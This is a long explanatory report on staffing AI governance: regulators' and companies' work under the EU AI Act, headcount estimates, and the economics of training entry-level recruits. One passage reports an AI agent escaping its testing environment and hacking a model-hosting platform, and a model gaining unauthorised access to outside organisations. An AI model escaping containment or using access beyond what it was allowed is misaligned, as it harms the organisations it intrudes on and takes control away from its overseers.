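# Training and hiring people for AI governance: skills, shortages and early-career recruitment

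## What AI governance work involves and who does it

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of making and enforcing them. Civil servants, lawyers, engineers, academics and compliance officers all do this work, and they seldom have the same training. Some understand how AI models work but have no experience of lawmaking, and some veteran civil servants don't know what a model evaluation measures. Whether the field needs more people, and whether hiring them early in their careers would help, depends a good deal on what work they would do.

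### The work and the employers

Much AI governance work involves writing rules. The European Union's main AI law is the AI Act, passed in 2024 and brought into force in stages. In the United States, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a federal government moving towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. Drafters settle seemingly small details, such as numerical thresholds, that determine who the law covers. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots) falls into the most heavily regulated class by default if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise policymakers to build in a way of changing them.

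Think tanks, non-profits and universities do most policy research. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy is a typical example. The state's governor requested it in September 2024, and scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote it. The report takes no position on any particular bill but sets out principles that officials could use when drafting one.

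Governments handle enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Just before that date, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget.

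Other governments have focused on testing models. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) describes how Britain set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to evaluate and research advanced systems, and how the United States, Japan and Canada announced similar bodies. It also covers standards work, which outsiders rarely notice. Legislators tend to state a goal and leave the technical detail to bodies such as ISO/IEC or Europe's CEN and CENELEC, whose committees draw mostly on people from the industry concerned. This does little harm when a standard is meant to let two devices connect, but it is more awkward when the standard determines what a developer must do to obey the law, because the people writing it then have a stake in keeping compliance cheap.

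Inside AI companies, governance work is compliance. The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they meet the AI Act. Makers of the most capable models who sign it must say who is responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that those responsible need staff, money, information and computing power. Ordinary firms far outnumber AI companies and have smaller duties. As Soares explains, businesses that use AI must now label certain AI-made content and tell people when they run emotion-recognition systems on them. An advertising agency may need someone who can decide whether a deepfake counts as "evidently" satirical, an exception that specialists already find vague.

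### One task: judging a developer's safety report

Regulators such as the AI Office now have to read developers' accounts of their own safety work and decide whether to accept them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026, with extra questions for the makers of models "with systemic risk", the Act's label for the most capable ones. In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office had reviewed documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic, found them insufficient and sent formal requests. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

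*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each company that has signed it to write a safety framework. The framework gives the company's criteria for calling a risk acceptable, sorts risks into tiers, describes the protections the company would need at each tier, and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Before releasing a model, the company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again from the first step. The company sends the unredacted framework to the AI Office.

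So the company sets the standard that its own model has to meet. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that decisions about what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing all shape a model's safety profile, yet developers don't have to disclose them as decisions. Spotting them takes technical fluency, which means knowing enough about how AI systems are built, tested and run to judge technical claims and turn them into policy. Suppose the company reports that its model failed a set of hacking tests and therefore belongs in the lowest risk tier. A technically fluent reader will want to know how many attempts the model had, whether it had the tools a real attacker would have, and whether failing these tests predicts anything about its behaviour outside them. A 2024 position paper by Reuel and colleagues noted that many risks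 had no evaluation, and that researchers disagreed about how far to trust the evaluations that did exist.

Aviation provides an example of what can happen when regulators lack technical fluency. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software ended up in a low-risk category and so escaped closer scrutiny. The case suggests that expertise matters but does not show how much, because limited resources and pressure from industry also played a part.

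Reviewing companies' documents for the EU AI Office takes legal skill, because a reviewer who finds them insufficient has to say so in terms that support a direct evaluation of the model. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can demand documents and, if those prove insufficient, evaluate the model itself, with access that may extend to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require changes or, in the extreme case, have the model withdrawn from the market. A company that breaks its obligations, or fails to answer a request for information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

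It is also unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. Both happened during testing, and lawyers cited by Constantin say the Act's research exemption covers testing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that legal experts were already questioning in September how far the Act's powers extend. If the lawyers are right, an engineer at the AI Office could work out exactly how the agent got out, and the office might still have no power to act.

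The AI Office can then open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company, and the Commission can turn promises made there into binding commitments. Deciding when to offer a dialogue and which promises to accept takes institutional knowledge, which is an understanding of how agencies, legislatures, courts and regulators work in practice. Much of it is learned only on the job. Christoph points to the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. Officials opened proceedings against X within months of the rules applying, and platforms changed their behaviour even though no fines were imposed in the first year. The team behind those cases had years of competition enforcement to draw on. If the AI Office accepts vague assurances in its first dialogues, Christoph expects developers to conclude that it is unwilling to confront them. He made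 this forecast in May, before the powers existed.

Few people have all of these skills, so offices mostly combine people who each have some of them. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission told Parliament that most of the AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The regulation and compliance team is separate. This arrangement works only as well as the two groups can explain things to each other, which is one reason employers prize people who can follow both technical and regulatory discussions.

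### Technical AI governance

Some of this work is called technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". The paper describes three uses for it. It can identify where rules are needed, as when someone tracking progress in video generation warns that convincing deepfakes are coming. It can inform a choice between rules, such as whether to make developers register their models or disclose what is in them. It can also improve the options, for example by giving outside auditors better ways to test a model without seeing its inner workings.

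"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" arranges the problems in a grid. One side lists six things a governing body might want to do: assess systems, get access to them, verify claims about them, secure them, turn legal goals into technical requirements ("operationalization"), and monitor the wider industry. For the first four, the other side divides the work by whether it applies to data, computing power, models or deployment. For instance, confirming where a given chip is located and what it is computing falls under "verify" and "computing power".

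Technical AI governance is distinct from AI safety research, though the same people often do both. Training a model to refuse requests for malware is safety research, while working out how a regulator could check that the refusals hold up is technical AI governance. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that technical governance work has limits. Many of the tools they list are hypothetical, some could be used for surveillance as easily as for oversight, and questions such as which countries get a say in international rules have no engineering answer.

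The position paper, which has several of the same authors, argues that this matters for hiring. Reuel and colleagues compared what AI policy documents from the EU, the United States and China demanded with what researchers could do in 2024, and found large gaps. European and American rules required developers to notify the government about very large training runs, but no method existed for checking whether someone was secretly conducting one. The EU also required developers to look for bias in their data, but there was no agreed technical definition of fairness to measure it against. Without such a method or definition, a regulator cannot enforce the rule, however many people it hires.

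The other half of the paper's case is that tools need technical experts, who have to inform the priorities, turn them into requirements that someone can check, and then do the checking. The evidence for this half is thinner, and the paper concedes that there was little empirical work on how prepared governments were. Its claim that governments lack such experts is plausible, but its survey of policy documents, which is the stronger part of the paper, does not bear on that claim.

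The worry that governments lack AI expertise predates the current technology. In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) responded to prominent figures, including DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who thought it was too early to regulate AI. They replied that governments were already making AI policy piecemeal, through research funding, driverless-car rules and patent law, without enough expertise. For example, when drivers reported that their Toyotas were accelerating unintentionally, the US Department of Transportation had to bring in NASA to help investigate the control systems. Brundage and Bryson distinguished the scattering of expertise across agencies, which they thought partly unavoidable and even desirable, from a shortage of expertise overall. As a way to address the shortage, they admired ARPA-E, an energy research agency whose founding law let it hire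 top talent quickly and at competitive pay. This approach helps governments recruit established experts. Brundage and Bryson also regretted that most top AI students chose industry or academia over government, but they had no particular plan for recruiting beginners.

### How many people do it

The most usable count is in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). About 600 do technical safety research and 500 do non-technical work, which includes governance, policy and advocacy. The same author estimated that 100 did non-technical work in 2022.

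A fivefold rise in three years would mean growth of about 70 per cent a year. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives the growth rate for governance and policy as 30 per cent, which would take 100 people to only about 220 over the same period. The earlier figure was probably too low. If growth continued at 30 per cent, extrapolating from the 2025 figure would give roughly 650 people by late 2026, but no one has counted them.

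The figure of 500 is uncertain for other reasons too. The author built a list of organisations from web searches and guessed how many people at each one did relevant work. A researcher at one university centre, which was listed as having 25 such people, thought perhaps a quarter of them fitted. Others objected that whole organisations were missing, especially in China. The categories also do not match the work very well. Most of the British institute's staff, who test models for a government, are counted as technical, while campaign groups are counted as governance.

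Most importantly, the count covers only organisations with a declared interest in AI safety. It leaves out people such as compliance officers at banks, lawyers at advertising agencies and legislative aides who handle AI along with other subjects. Under the definition of AI governance used here, the true number must be well into the thousands, though nobody can say how many thousands. The figure of about 500 is best read as the size of the specialist core, which most of the training programmes prepare people for.

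### Getting in, and what early hiring might do

People in the field call the steps from first interest to senior work the talent pipeline. A typical route is a course or degree, then a fellowship or internship, then a first job and eventually a senior role. A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually paid post for training, research or placement, meaning assignment to a host such as an agency, a legislator's office or a think tank. TechCongress and Horizon run such programmes in the United States. Entry-level jobs are those open to people with at most two years of relevant experience.

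Many people enter AI governance mid-career. Reuel and colleagues list ways for working AI researchers to get involved, such as sitting on a standards committee or an advisory panel, or founding an auditing firm. Someone who moves to a regulator after ten years of training models is a senior technical expert but new to policy work, since people don't learn in a research lab how a legislative file moves through the Commission.

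People who say that early-career hiring helps may mean that it improves the work now or that it provides more experienced staff later. In the first case, a recent graduate who has run model evaluations might join the AI Office and notice a flaw in a developer's tests, so the office asks a better question that month. In the second, a graduate who learns the institution at 25 might be a capable head of unit at 38. Either benefit can occur without the other, because a junior hire may be useful at once but leave for industry after two years, or may slow everyone down for a year but become valuable later. Much depends on supervision capacity, which is how many junior people the experienced staff can train without their own work suffering too much.

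The AI Office has reason to care about both. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, and a graduate who starts in 2027 will have missed them. But Christoph also cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and the experienced people on that team will have needed a first job in the field.

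## Arguments for and against hiring at entry level

### Where experienced staff come from

One argument for hiring at entry level is that if no employer in AI governance hires beginners, nobody will have ten years' experience in the field ten years from now. This is hard to dispute for the labour market as a whole, since all senior staff once had a first job, but it is weaker for a single field. The AI Office, for example, can hire an engineer trained at an AI company or a competition lawyer from elsewhere in the Commission, without paying for their early training itself. The argument therefore supports entry-level hiring only if there are too few suitable outsiders, or if they lack something that people who started their careers in the field have.

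The career histories of the people now running AI governance teams are not yet a fair test of whether cutting junior posts is dangerous. So few people worked in the field in 2022 that hardly any of today's senior staff could have started in junior governance posts. A better test would be whether senior posts in the 2030s take longer to fill at offices that stop hiring juniors now.

A related argument is that early posts shape later careers. Someone who spends two years in a legislator's office at 24 makes contacts, finds out which jobs exist and may never leave the field. The obvious reply is that people who apply for such posts already want to work on AI policy, and many would have found another way in. Counting how many former fellows still work in the field can't show how many would be there without the post. The fair way to measure the post's effect is to compare people who got a place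 with finalists who narrowly missed one.

### What beginners learn and what they already know

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, governance jobs tend to require knowing which agencies exist and what they do, getting things through a bureaucracy, sensing when the political timing is right, and putting up with partial wins. These are hard to learn from books, so employers often expect applicants to have interned in government already. Applicants can meet that expectation only if someone offers the internships.

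This is a good argument for giving people experience, but it applies at any age, since an engineer who joins a regulator at 45 has to learn the same things. A graduate has the advantage only if she learns faster, costs less while learning, or has more years left to use what she learned. She does have more years left, provided she stays. An office could check whether graduates learn faster by recording how long they and mid-career entrants each take before a supervisor lets them handle a request for information alone.

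Some young recruits also have knowledge that an office lacks. A graduate who spent last year running evaluations on current models may understand them better than an official whose technical training ended in 2015. Unlike the benefits in the earlier arguments, this one would be immediate. But the graduate's knowledge will go out of date, and a recruit from an AI company would probably know the current models better than either the graduate or the official. An office could easily test for this advantage by having new graduates and experienced officials review the same safety report from a developer. Outside evaluators, who don't know who wrote each review, could then count the real flaws each one identified.

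### What supervision costs

Recruits take up the time of the people who train them, and employers in the field say that people who can do this training are scarce. How much this matters depends on quantities that an office could estimate. The following numbers are invented for illustration and exclude pay.

Suppose a senior member of staff produces 1 unit of work a year, and a recruit produces 0.3 units in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 0.9 in the third. Suppose the recruit also takes up 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 of a senior's time in those years. The recruit's net contribution each year is their output minus the senior work lost. If 80 per cent of recruits stay from each year to the next, a recruit has a 0.8 chance of still being there in the second year and a 0.64 chance in the third, so the office should multiply the net contribution for each of those years by the matching chance.

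| Year | Recruit's output | Senior work lost | Net, if the recruit is still there | Expected net, 80% stay | Expected net, 50% stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Total | | | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The office gains nothing in the first year, regardless of retention. Over three years it gains about 0.90 units if 80 per cent of recruits stay, and about half that, 0.44, if 50 per cent do. If recruits who reach the fourth year work at full output without supervision, that year adds another 0.51 units at 80 per cent retention but only 0.13 at 50 per cent.

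The result is quite sensitive to the first-year figures. If a recruit takes 0.5 of a senior's time instead of 0.3, the office loses 0.2 units in the first year, and the three-year gain at 80 per cent retention falls from 0.90 to 0.70.

Three first-year recruits would also take up 0.9 of one senior's time. Total output would stay at about 1 unit, but the work would change. The recruits, who can each do 0.3 of a senior's job, may not be able to decide which promises to accept from an AI company in a structured dialogue, and the senior who could would be busy training them. This is a serious objection to hiring juniors into a small team with a single expert, and I doubt an average figure for the field would resolve it.

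One reply is that entry-level recruits don't need a scarce expert as their supervisor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that, in technical research, a good research manager need not be a great researcher. A manager could teach recruits to write, plan and use the office's procedures, and leave technical questions to the expert. If supervisors logged their hours for a year, the logs would show how much supervision an office could shift from experts to managers.

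### Who pays to train people who leave

Losing trained staff hurts the employer who trained them, but the effect on the field depends on where they go. If everyone who leaves in the illustration continues in AI governance elsewhere, with the same output and need for supervision, the field gains 1.30 units over three years whether retention is 80 or 50 per cent. If half of the leavers stay in the field, it gains about 1.10 units at 80 per cent retention and 0.87 at 50 per cent. These figures overstate the gain, because someone who moves has to learn a new organisation and may take a job that an equally good person would have filled.

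The standard economic account of who pays for training comes from Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962). Becker divided on-the-job training into general and specific, though most training is a mixture of the two. General training makes a worker more productive at other employers too, as when a doctor trains at one hospital and moves to another. Specific training raises productivity more at the employer that provides it than at others, as when a worker learns how one particular organisation works.

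Becker's condition for an employer who trains someone in the first period is

MP + G = W + C

where MP is what the recruit could have produced without spending time on training, W is the recruit's wage, and C is the full cost of training, including the output lost while learning. G is the employer's return: the present value of whatever the worker later produces over and above later wages.

In a competitive labour market, fully general training raises the wage other employers would offer by as much as it raises output. The employer that provided the training has to match that wage or lose the worker, so G is zero and the equation becomes W = MP − C. The recruit pays for all of the training by accepting a lower wage during it. Fully specific training does not raise other employers' offers, so the employer that provides it can keep some of the return and will pay some of the cost. But it loses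 its investment if the worker quits. Becker therefore expected the two sides to share the costs and returns, with the employer paying the worker somewhat more than she could get elsewhere so that she stays.

Technical fluency is mostly a general skill, since someone who understands evaluations is at least as useful to an AI company as to a regulator. Knowledge of the AI Office's own files and colleagues is specific to that office. A lot of institutional knowledge falls in between, such as how the Commission handles a case, which is useful both inside the Commission and to a company trying to predict what it will do next.

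Becker's example of an employer that gets this wrong is the American military, which paid for at least part of the training of pilots and mechanics and then paid them less than civilian employers would. It attracted plenty of trainees but lost many at the end of their first term, most often those with skills that civilian employers wanted. Well over 90 per cent of US commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. A regulator on a fixed pay scale is in much the same position. Raff (2018), in *Growing and Retaining AI Talent for the United States Government*, put the average salary of an American data scientist at $120,931, equal to a mid-range salary in GS-15, a federal grade normally reserved for senior staff. To match the market, an agency would have had to hire new data scientists at that grade, with no prospect of promotion. However, the airlines did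 get trained pilots, and Becker pointed out that the military survived and even thrived.

In Becker's competitive market, nobody trains too little, because workers buy as much general training as is worthwhile by accepting lower wages. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, explain why this often fails. Many recruits can't live on a very low wage and can't borrow against future earnings, so in AI governance, unpaid or badly paid posts go to people with savings. An employer may also promise recruits training and then use them as cheap labour, and they can't easily enforce the promise because mentoring and advice are hard to write into a contract.

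Employers also don't behave as Becker's theory predicts. Acemoglu and Pischke cite a 1991 survey of German apprenticeships, which teach largely general skills to a set curriculum. An apprentice cost the employer almost DM 30,000 a year and produced about DM 12,000 worth of work. Even on assumptions chosen to minimise the estimated loss, firms with more than 500 employees lost about DM 7,500 a year on each apprentice. Acemoglu and Pischke attribute this to imperfect labour markets. They argue that because changing jobs is costly and other employers can't see how good a worker is, training raises wages by less than output. The employer keeps the difference, which makes some general training worth paying for.

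An employer that looks only at its own profit still provides too little training, because it stops when another hour would cost it more than it would get back. It ignores the benefit to the worker and to any future employer that pays the trained worker less than her work is worth. If, in the illustration, half of the recruits leave each year and recruiting someone takes the equivalent of 0.6 units of work, the office expects only 0.44 units in return and turns the hire down. If the leavers would all have stayed in AI governance, the field gives up a net 0.70 units.

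This gives anyone who cares about the whole field, such as a government or a foundation, a reason to pay part of the cost. Acemoglu and Pischke warn that a subsidy can be wasted when nobody can observe the training. A foundation that pays a junior's salary in an agency may get a trained official, or may just give the agency a free assistant. Germany deals with this by having outside bodies monitor the curriculum and examine apprentices. But certificates also show other employers whom to poach.

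The theory concerns employers that maximise profit, so it is uncertain how far it applies to public bodies and non-profits. A non-profit may be very pleased when a trainee leaves for the AI Office, but a Commission head of unit with a backlog probably won't be pleased to lose one, even if the Commission as a whole benefits.

### If there isn't much time

All the returns in the illustration come after the first year. If the work matters only in year one, hiring the recruit gains nothing, whatever the retention rate, and it does harm if supervision takes more than 0.3 of a senior's time.

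Some people who know the technology well think time may be that short. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that agents smarter than any living human could exist within the next couple of years. An office that shared this view should prefer people who are useful immediately. To use invented numbers again, an experienced engineer who produced 0.7 units in her first year and took 0.1 of a senior's time would give the office 0.6 units straight away, while the graduate would give it nothing.

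The usual reply is that nobody knows how much time there is. If an office thinks there is a 50% chance that only the first year counts, the recruit's expected contribution falls from 0.90 to 0.45 units, which is still positive. If progress turns out slower than Benton expects, an office that hired no beginners will have saved nothing and will be short of staff in 2030. Some recruits may also do better than the illustration assumes. A graduate who has already done a year of evaluation work could be worth more than she costs within months.

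Trends in AI capabilities will eventually show who was right, but too late to help with this year's hiring. Until then, an office can consider the timing of its own work. An office that must set precedents in its first months of enforcement has a much stronger reason to avoid hiring beginners than one whose main duty is to supervise companies for the next twenty years.

### When AI does the junior work

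Employers have long had trainees do useful work while they learn, so that the training is not a loss if they leave. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano, gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. The firm recovers the cost of training from the fees, and the associate accepts lower pay for the chance to learn. AI now does much of this kind of work, which in a policy office might include summarising consultation responses, tracking bills or writing the first draft of a briefing.

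*Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Luis Rayo, models two effects of AI on apprenticeships, as described in Kellogg Insight (2026). AI raises the floor, which is the level of skill at which an apprentice becomes useful at all. Rayo says that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". AI may also raise the ceiling, because a trained expert can produce more with it. An apprenticeship is worth more when the gap between the floor and the ceiling is wider.

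Garicano and Rayo measure the gap by dividing the output of a fully trained person by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), careers are certain to be at least as profitable as they were before AI. Suppose a senior produces 1 unit and the least skilled person who can still beat AI produces 0.3. The ratio is 3.3, so the guarantee holds. If AI improved until a person had to produce 0.4 units to beat it, and seniors' output stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 2.5. Some careers might still be viable, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

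Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that AI takes over most routine work, so that a first-year recruit contributes only 0.1 units, but raises a third-year recruit's contribution to 1.2. With 80 per cent retention, the total is still about 0.90. With 50 per cent, it drops from 0.44 to 0.31, because the employer bears the extra loss in the first year and the recruit has often left before the gain in the third. If AI also makes senior staff more productive, each hour they spend on supervision means more lost output, which the calculation leaves out.

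Employers can still have good reason to hire juniors despite AI, but they become more dependent on keeping the people they train. AI may also make juniors harder to train. Someone who has never summarised two hundred consultation responses may not notice when a model's summary omits the most important one. An office could test this by having some recruits do the routine work by hand for their first few months while others supervise a model, then asking both groups to check the same faulty summary a year later.

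### The alternatives to hiring beginners

Hiring experienced people from AI companies would avoid the lost first year, at least in technical roles. In late 2026, some of those people wanted to leave. On 8 October, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He argued that the companies' safety efforts weren't slowing a dangerous race and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

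Bengio invited people to join him and others doing technical safety work outside the main companies, rather than to work for regulators. These others include LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. Benton's move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of companies' systems, is closer to governance. Either of them would be very good at assessing a developer's safety report but would still have to learn how a regulator works.

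Recruiting from AI companies can also weaken the companies' own safety work. Bengio admits that people who stay have far more information and resources than the public, and calls this a real reason to stay. If the safety staff most worried about the risks leave, the AI Office may gain a good reviewer, but the company's report may be worse. Former employees may also hold shares in the company they now regulate, or have friends there. And a few well-publicised resignations are weak evidence of how many people would take a civil-service salary. Better evidence would be how many of the people who left AI companies in 2026 went to public bodies, and how many of them are still there two years later.

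Another option is to retrain serving officials, who already have the institutional knowledge and the job. Raff's 2018 paper argued that federal agencies were unlikely to fix their pay scales soon and should develop their own talent around "AI champions", who lead an agency's AI work and teach colleagues. Managers have to give champions proper computing equipment, freedom to investigate a problem before promising a solution, and the right to say no. Raff also recommended classes at local universities, shared working sessions, team lunches and quicker approval for conference travel, which many agencies had been wary of since a 2012 memo restricted it.

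Raff warned that when the champion is promoted, her staff may follow her or leave for industry unless she has trained a successor, creating what he called an "AI vacuum". This is the same supervision problem at a more senior level. The proposal is sensible, but Raff gave no data on whether agencies that tried it kept their staff. He was also writing about agencies that use AI in their own work, and learning to apply machine learning to an agency's records differs from learning to judge whether a company's most advanced model is safe.

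An agency can also borrow experts, as the US Department of Transportation did when it had NASA engineers examine Toyota's cars. Raff suggested using contractors, who fall outside the federal pay scale and are easier to let go than permanent employees if they don't fit. Their firms may also know who in another agency has solved the same problem. Raff worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a firm that supplies such contractors. He also suggested funding a university research group for a year, which brings in a professor whom the agency could never afford to keep and graduate students whom it might hire later. He thought this worked only if the agency's own staff worked alongside the students.

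Borrowing experts suits a temporary problem, like the Toyota investigation. But supervising AI companies is ongoing work, and a borrowed expert leaves with everything they learned about the office. A contractor whose firm also advises AI companies may have a conflict of interest. An agency could judge the arrangement by whether its own staff can do the next investigation without help.

None of these alternatives rules out hiring beginners, and some would make it easier. An engineer from an AI company can both read safety reports and supervise graduates, and Raff's university groups are partly a way of finding recruits. It makes sense for an office with very few experts to hire or borrow experienced people first, then take on juniors once someone can teach them.

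### The grantmakers' dispute

Grantmakers, who decide which AI safety projects philanthropic foundations will fund, disagree about the same choice. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that there are only 30 to 60 of them worldwide, who together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, had to extend a recruitment deadline in 2026 because too few people had applied, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

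Many of those hired are young. Critics say that the people funding AI policy work have too little experience of direct advocacy to tell a good plan for influencing a legislature from a bad one. Careers advisers also tend to see grantmaking as a job for later in a career. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact work, says that grantmakers often first become excellent generalists in a particular field. Yet Julian Hazell, who made the estimate of 30 to 60, took his job at Coefficient Giving straight after graduate school.

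A governance grantmaker interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* defended hiring at entry level. In the grantmaker's view, experienced people who already care about AI risk are usually doing something too valuable to give up, so the choice is between a committed beginner and an experienced outsider who may not share the foundation's aims. The grantmaker thought it usually better to hire the beginner and allow time to learn, since commitment and initiative don't come from experience. The grantmaker also considered advocacy experience overrated, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked and often disagree with one another about it.

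If feedback in policy work is so poor that ten years of advocacy teaches little, a young grantmaker won't learn much from a few years of watching advocates either. And poor feedback limits only part of what experience teaches. A former legislative aide may not know which campaign changed a senator's mind but still see at once that a proposal is aimed at the wrong committee. The grantmaker had also started young and was defending a path that had worked for them, as the post points out.

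The same post claimed that there were almost no pools of people outside the AI safety community with experience building up a field. A commenter replied that the environmental, labour and civil-rights movements had been doing this for decades, and suggested that perhaps AI safety organisations weren't looking in the right places. The post's author conceded that such people exist but thought them hard to find, since few have job titles that identify them.

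A foundation could compare its young grantmakers' judgment with that of experienced outsiders without waiting years for its grants to succeed or fail. It could give both groups a set of old policy proposals, with the names removed, and ask them to predict which projects got their amendments adopted or their meetings held. If the outsiders did much better, the foundation would know what it was giving up by hiring for commitment.

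## What employers say they lack: interviews and surveys

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that there is "close to zero" public information on the needs of AI governance organisations. The fullest account it cites is from 2023, when Sam Clarke interviewed a small number of people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI labs.

Clarke's interviewees wanted people for policy development, which means working out what a government or company should do about AI in enough detail to act on. Few candidates could both judge whether a policy was worth having and work out what officials would have to do to bring it about. Some labs also wanted people who could win support inside the company for its chosen policies. A common complaint about junior researchers was that they knew too few facts, such as how a particular institution makes decisions or how governments had handled cybersecurity.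 The interviews took place before the EU passed the AI Act, and needs may have changed a good deal since.

### AI safety organisations

Most of the later evidence comes from organisations whose purpose is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* summarises a 2025 survey of 38 people who run such organisations. They had the most trouble finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the AI field. The summary doesn't say how many respondents mentioned each group.

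Some posts in public institutions require a particular nationality or a security clearance, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out, and some require a law or policy degree. Training can't change a candidate's citizenship, so a fellowship for Americans doesn't help an office in Brussels that can hire only Europeans. People also usually have to spend a lot of time in Washington to work on American policy, or in Brussels to work on EU policy.

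Policy experience is easier to supply. The leaders who answered the survey thought one to three years was plenty, and they defined it broadly, counting extensive reading, building relationships, understanding legislation, contributing to public consultations and legal work. Someone could get most of that in a single entry-level job. If they are right, a few more junior posts would relieve the shortage within about three years.

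It is odd, though, that employers struggle to find experience that takes only one to three years to get. Perhaps too few offices offer it. Or one to three years may be the least that employers would accept, and the people they can't find have much more. 80,000 Hours was writing to encourage job hunters, which would give it a reason to report the minimum.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* suggests that employers do want more. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. They wanted people who could lead work independently and "hit the ground running". BlueDot describes a typical policy lead as someone who has worked directly with government, has a strong network there, and has already turned technical research into clear memos. This is a senior role, so the description doesn't show what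 the same organisations would want in a junior analyst. BlueDot adds that a few impressive projects can stand in for years of experience.

The hiring managers also looked for signs that a candidate cares about AI risk. Their organisations mostly have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries at large technology companies, so they look for people who would accept lower pay.

BlueDot concludes that the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context, and recommends its own free 30-hour course as the remedy. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey named BlueDot's courses first when asked how to prepare, which gives the advice some outside support. Clarke's interviewees put less weight on context. They thought juniors put too much effort into learning who was working on what, which is easy to pick up later. BlueDot means something broader by context, including an understanding of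 the risks themselves. Still, taking a 30-hour course can't do much to distinguish an applicant when many others have taken it too.

### Engineers who don't know how government works

The most informative interviews come from MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs junior AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, from organisations including think tanks, labs, non-profits and government bodies. He conducted and analysed all the interviews himself, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. Most of the interviews concerned technical research, so the findings on governance rest on a smaller number, which he doesn't give.

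In governance, the main shortage was of people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies and regulatory mechanisms exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how policymaking works.

Suppose an engineer discovers that a developer's hacking tests are far too easy and writes an excellent memo urging a congressional committee to make the company repeat them. The memo is technically right, but the committee can't act on it. It can hold a hearing or draft a bill, but it doesn't supervise individual tests. An agency might already have the power to demand better ones under a law the engineer has never read.

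Interviewees described a lack of both knowledge and practical skill, which would cost very different amounts to fix. A short course could teach an engineer which agencies exist and what Congress can and can't do, but judging when a proposal has a chance, or keeping on good terms with an official who opposes it, takes practice. To provide that practice, the interviewees recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which they considered far more useful than having them write policy papers on their own.

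Placements need a host with time to spare, whereas one teacher can run a course for two hundred people. It would therefore help to know how many engineers fail because they lack the basic facts and how many because they lack judgement, but nobody has published a breakdown. An employer could produce one at little expense by giving applicants a short test on how government works, teaching those who fail it for a week, and seeing how many it would then hire.

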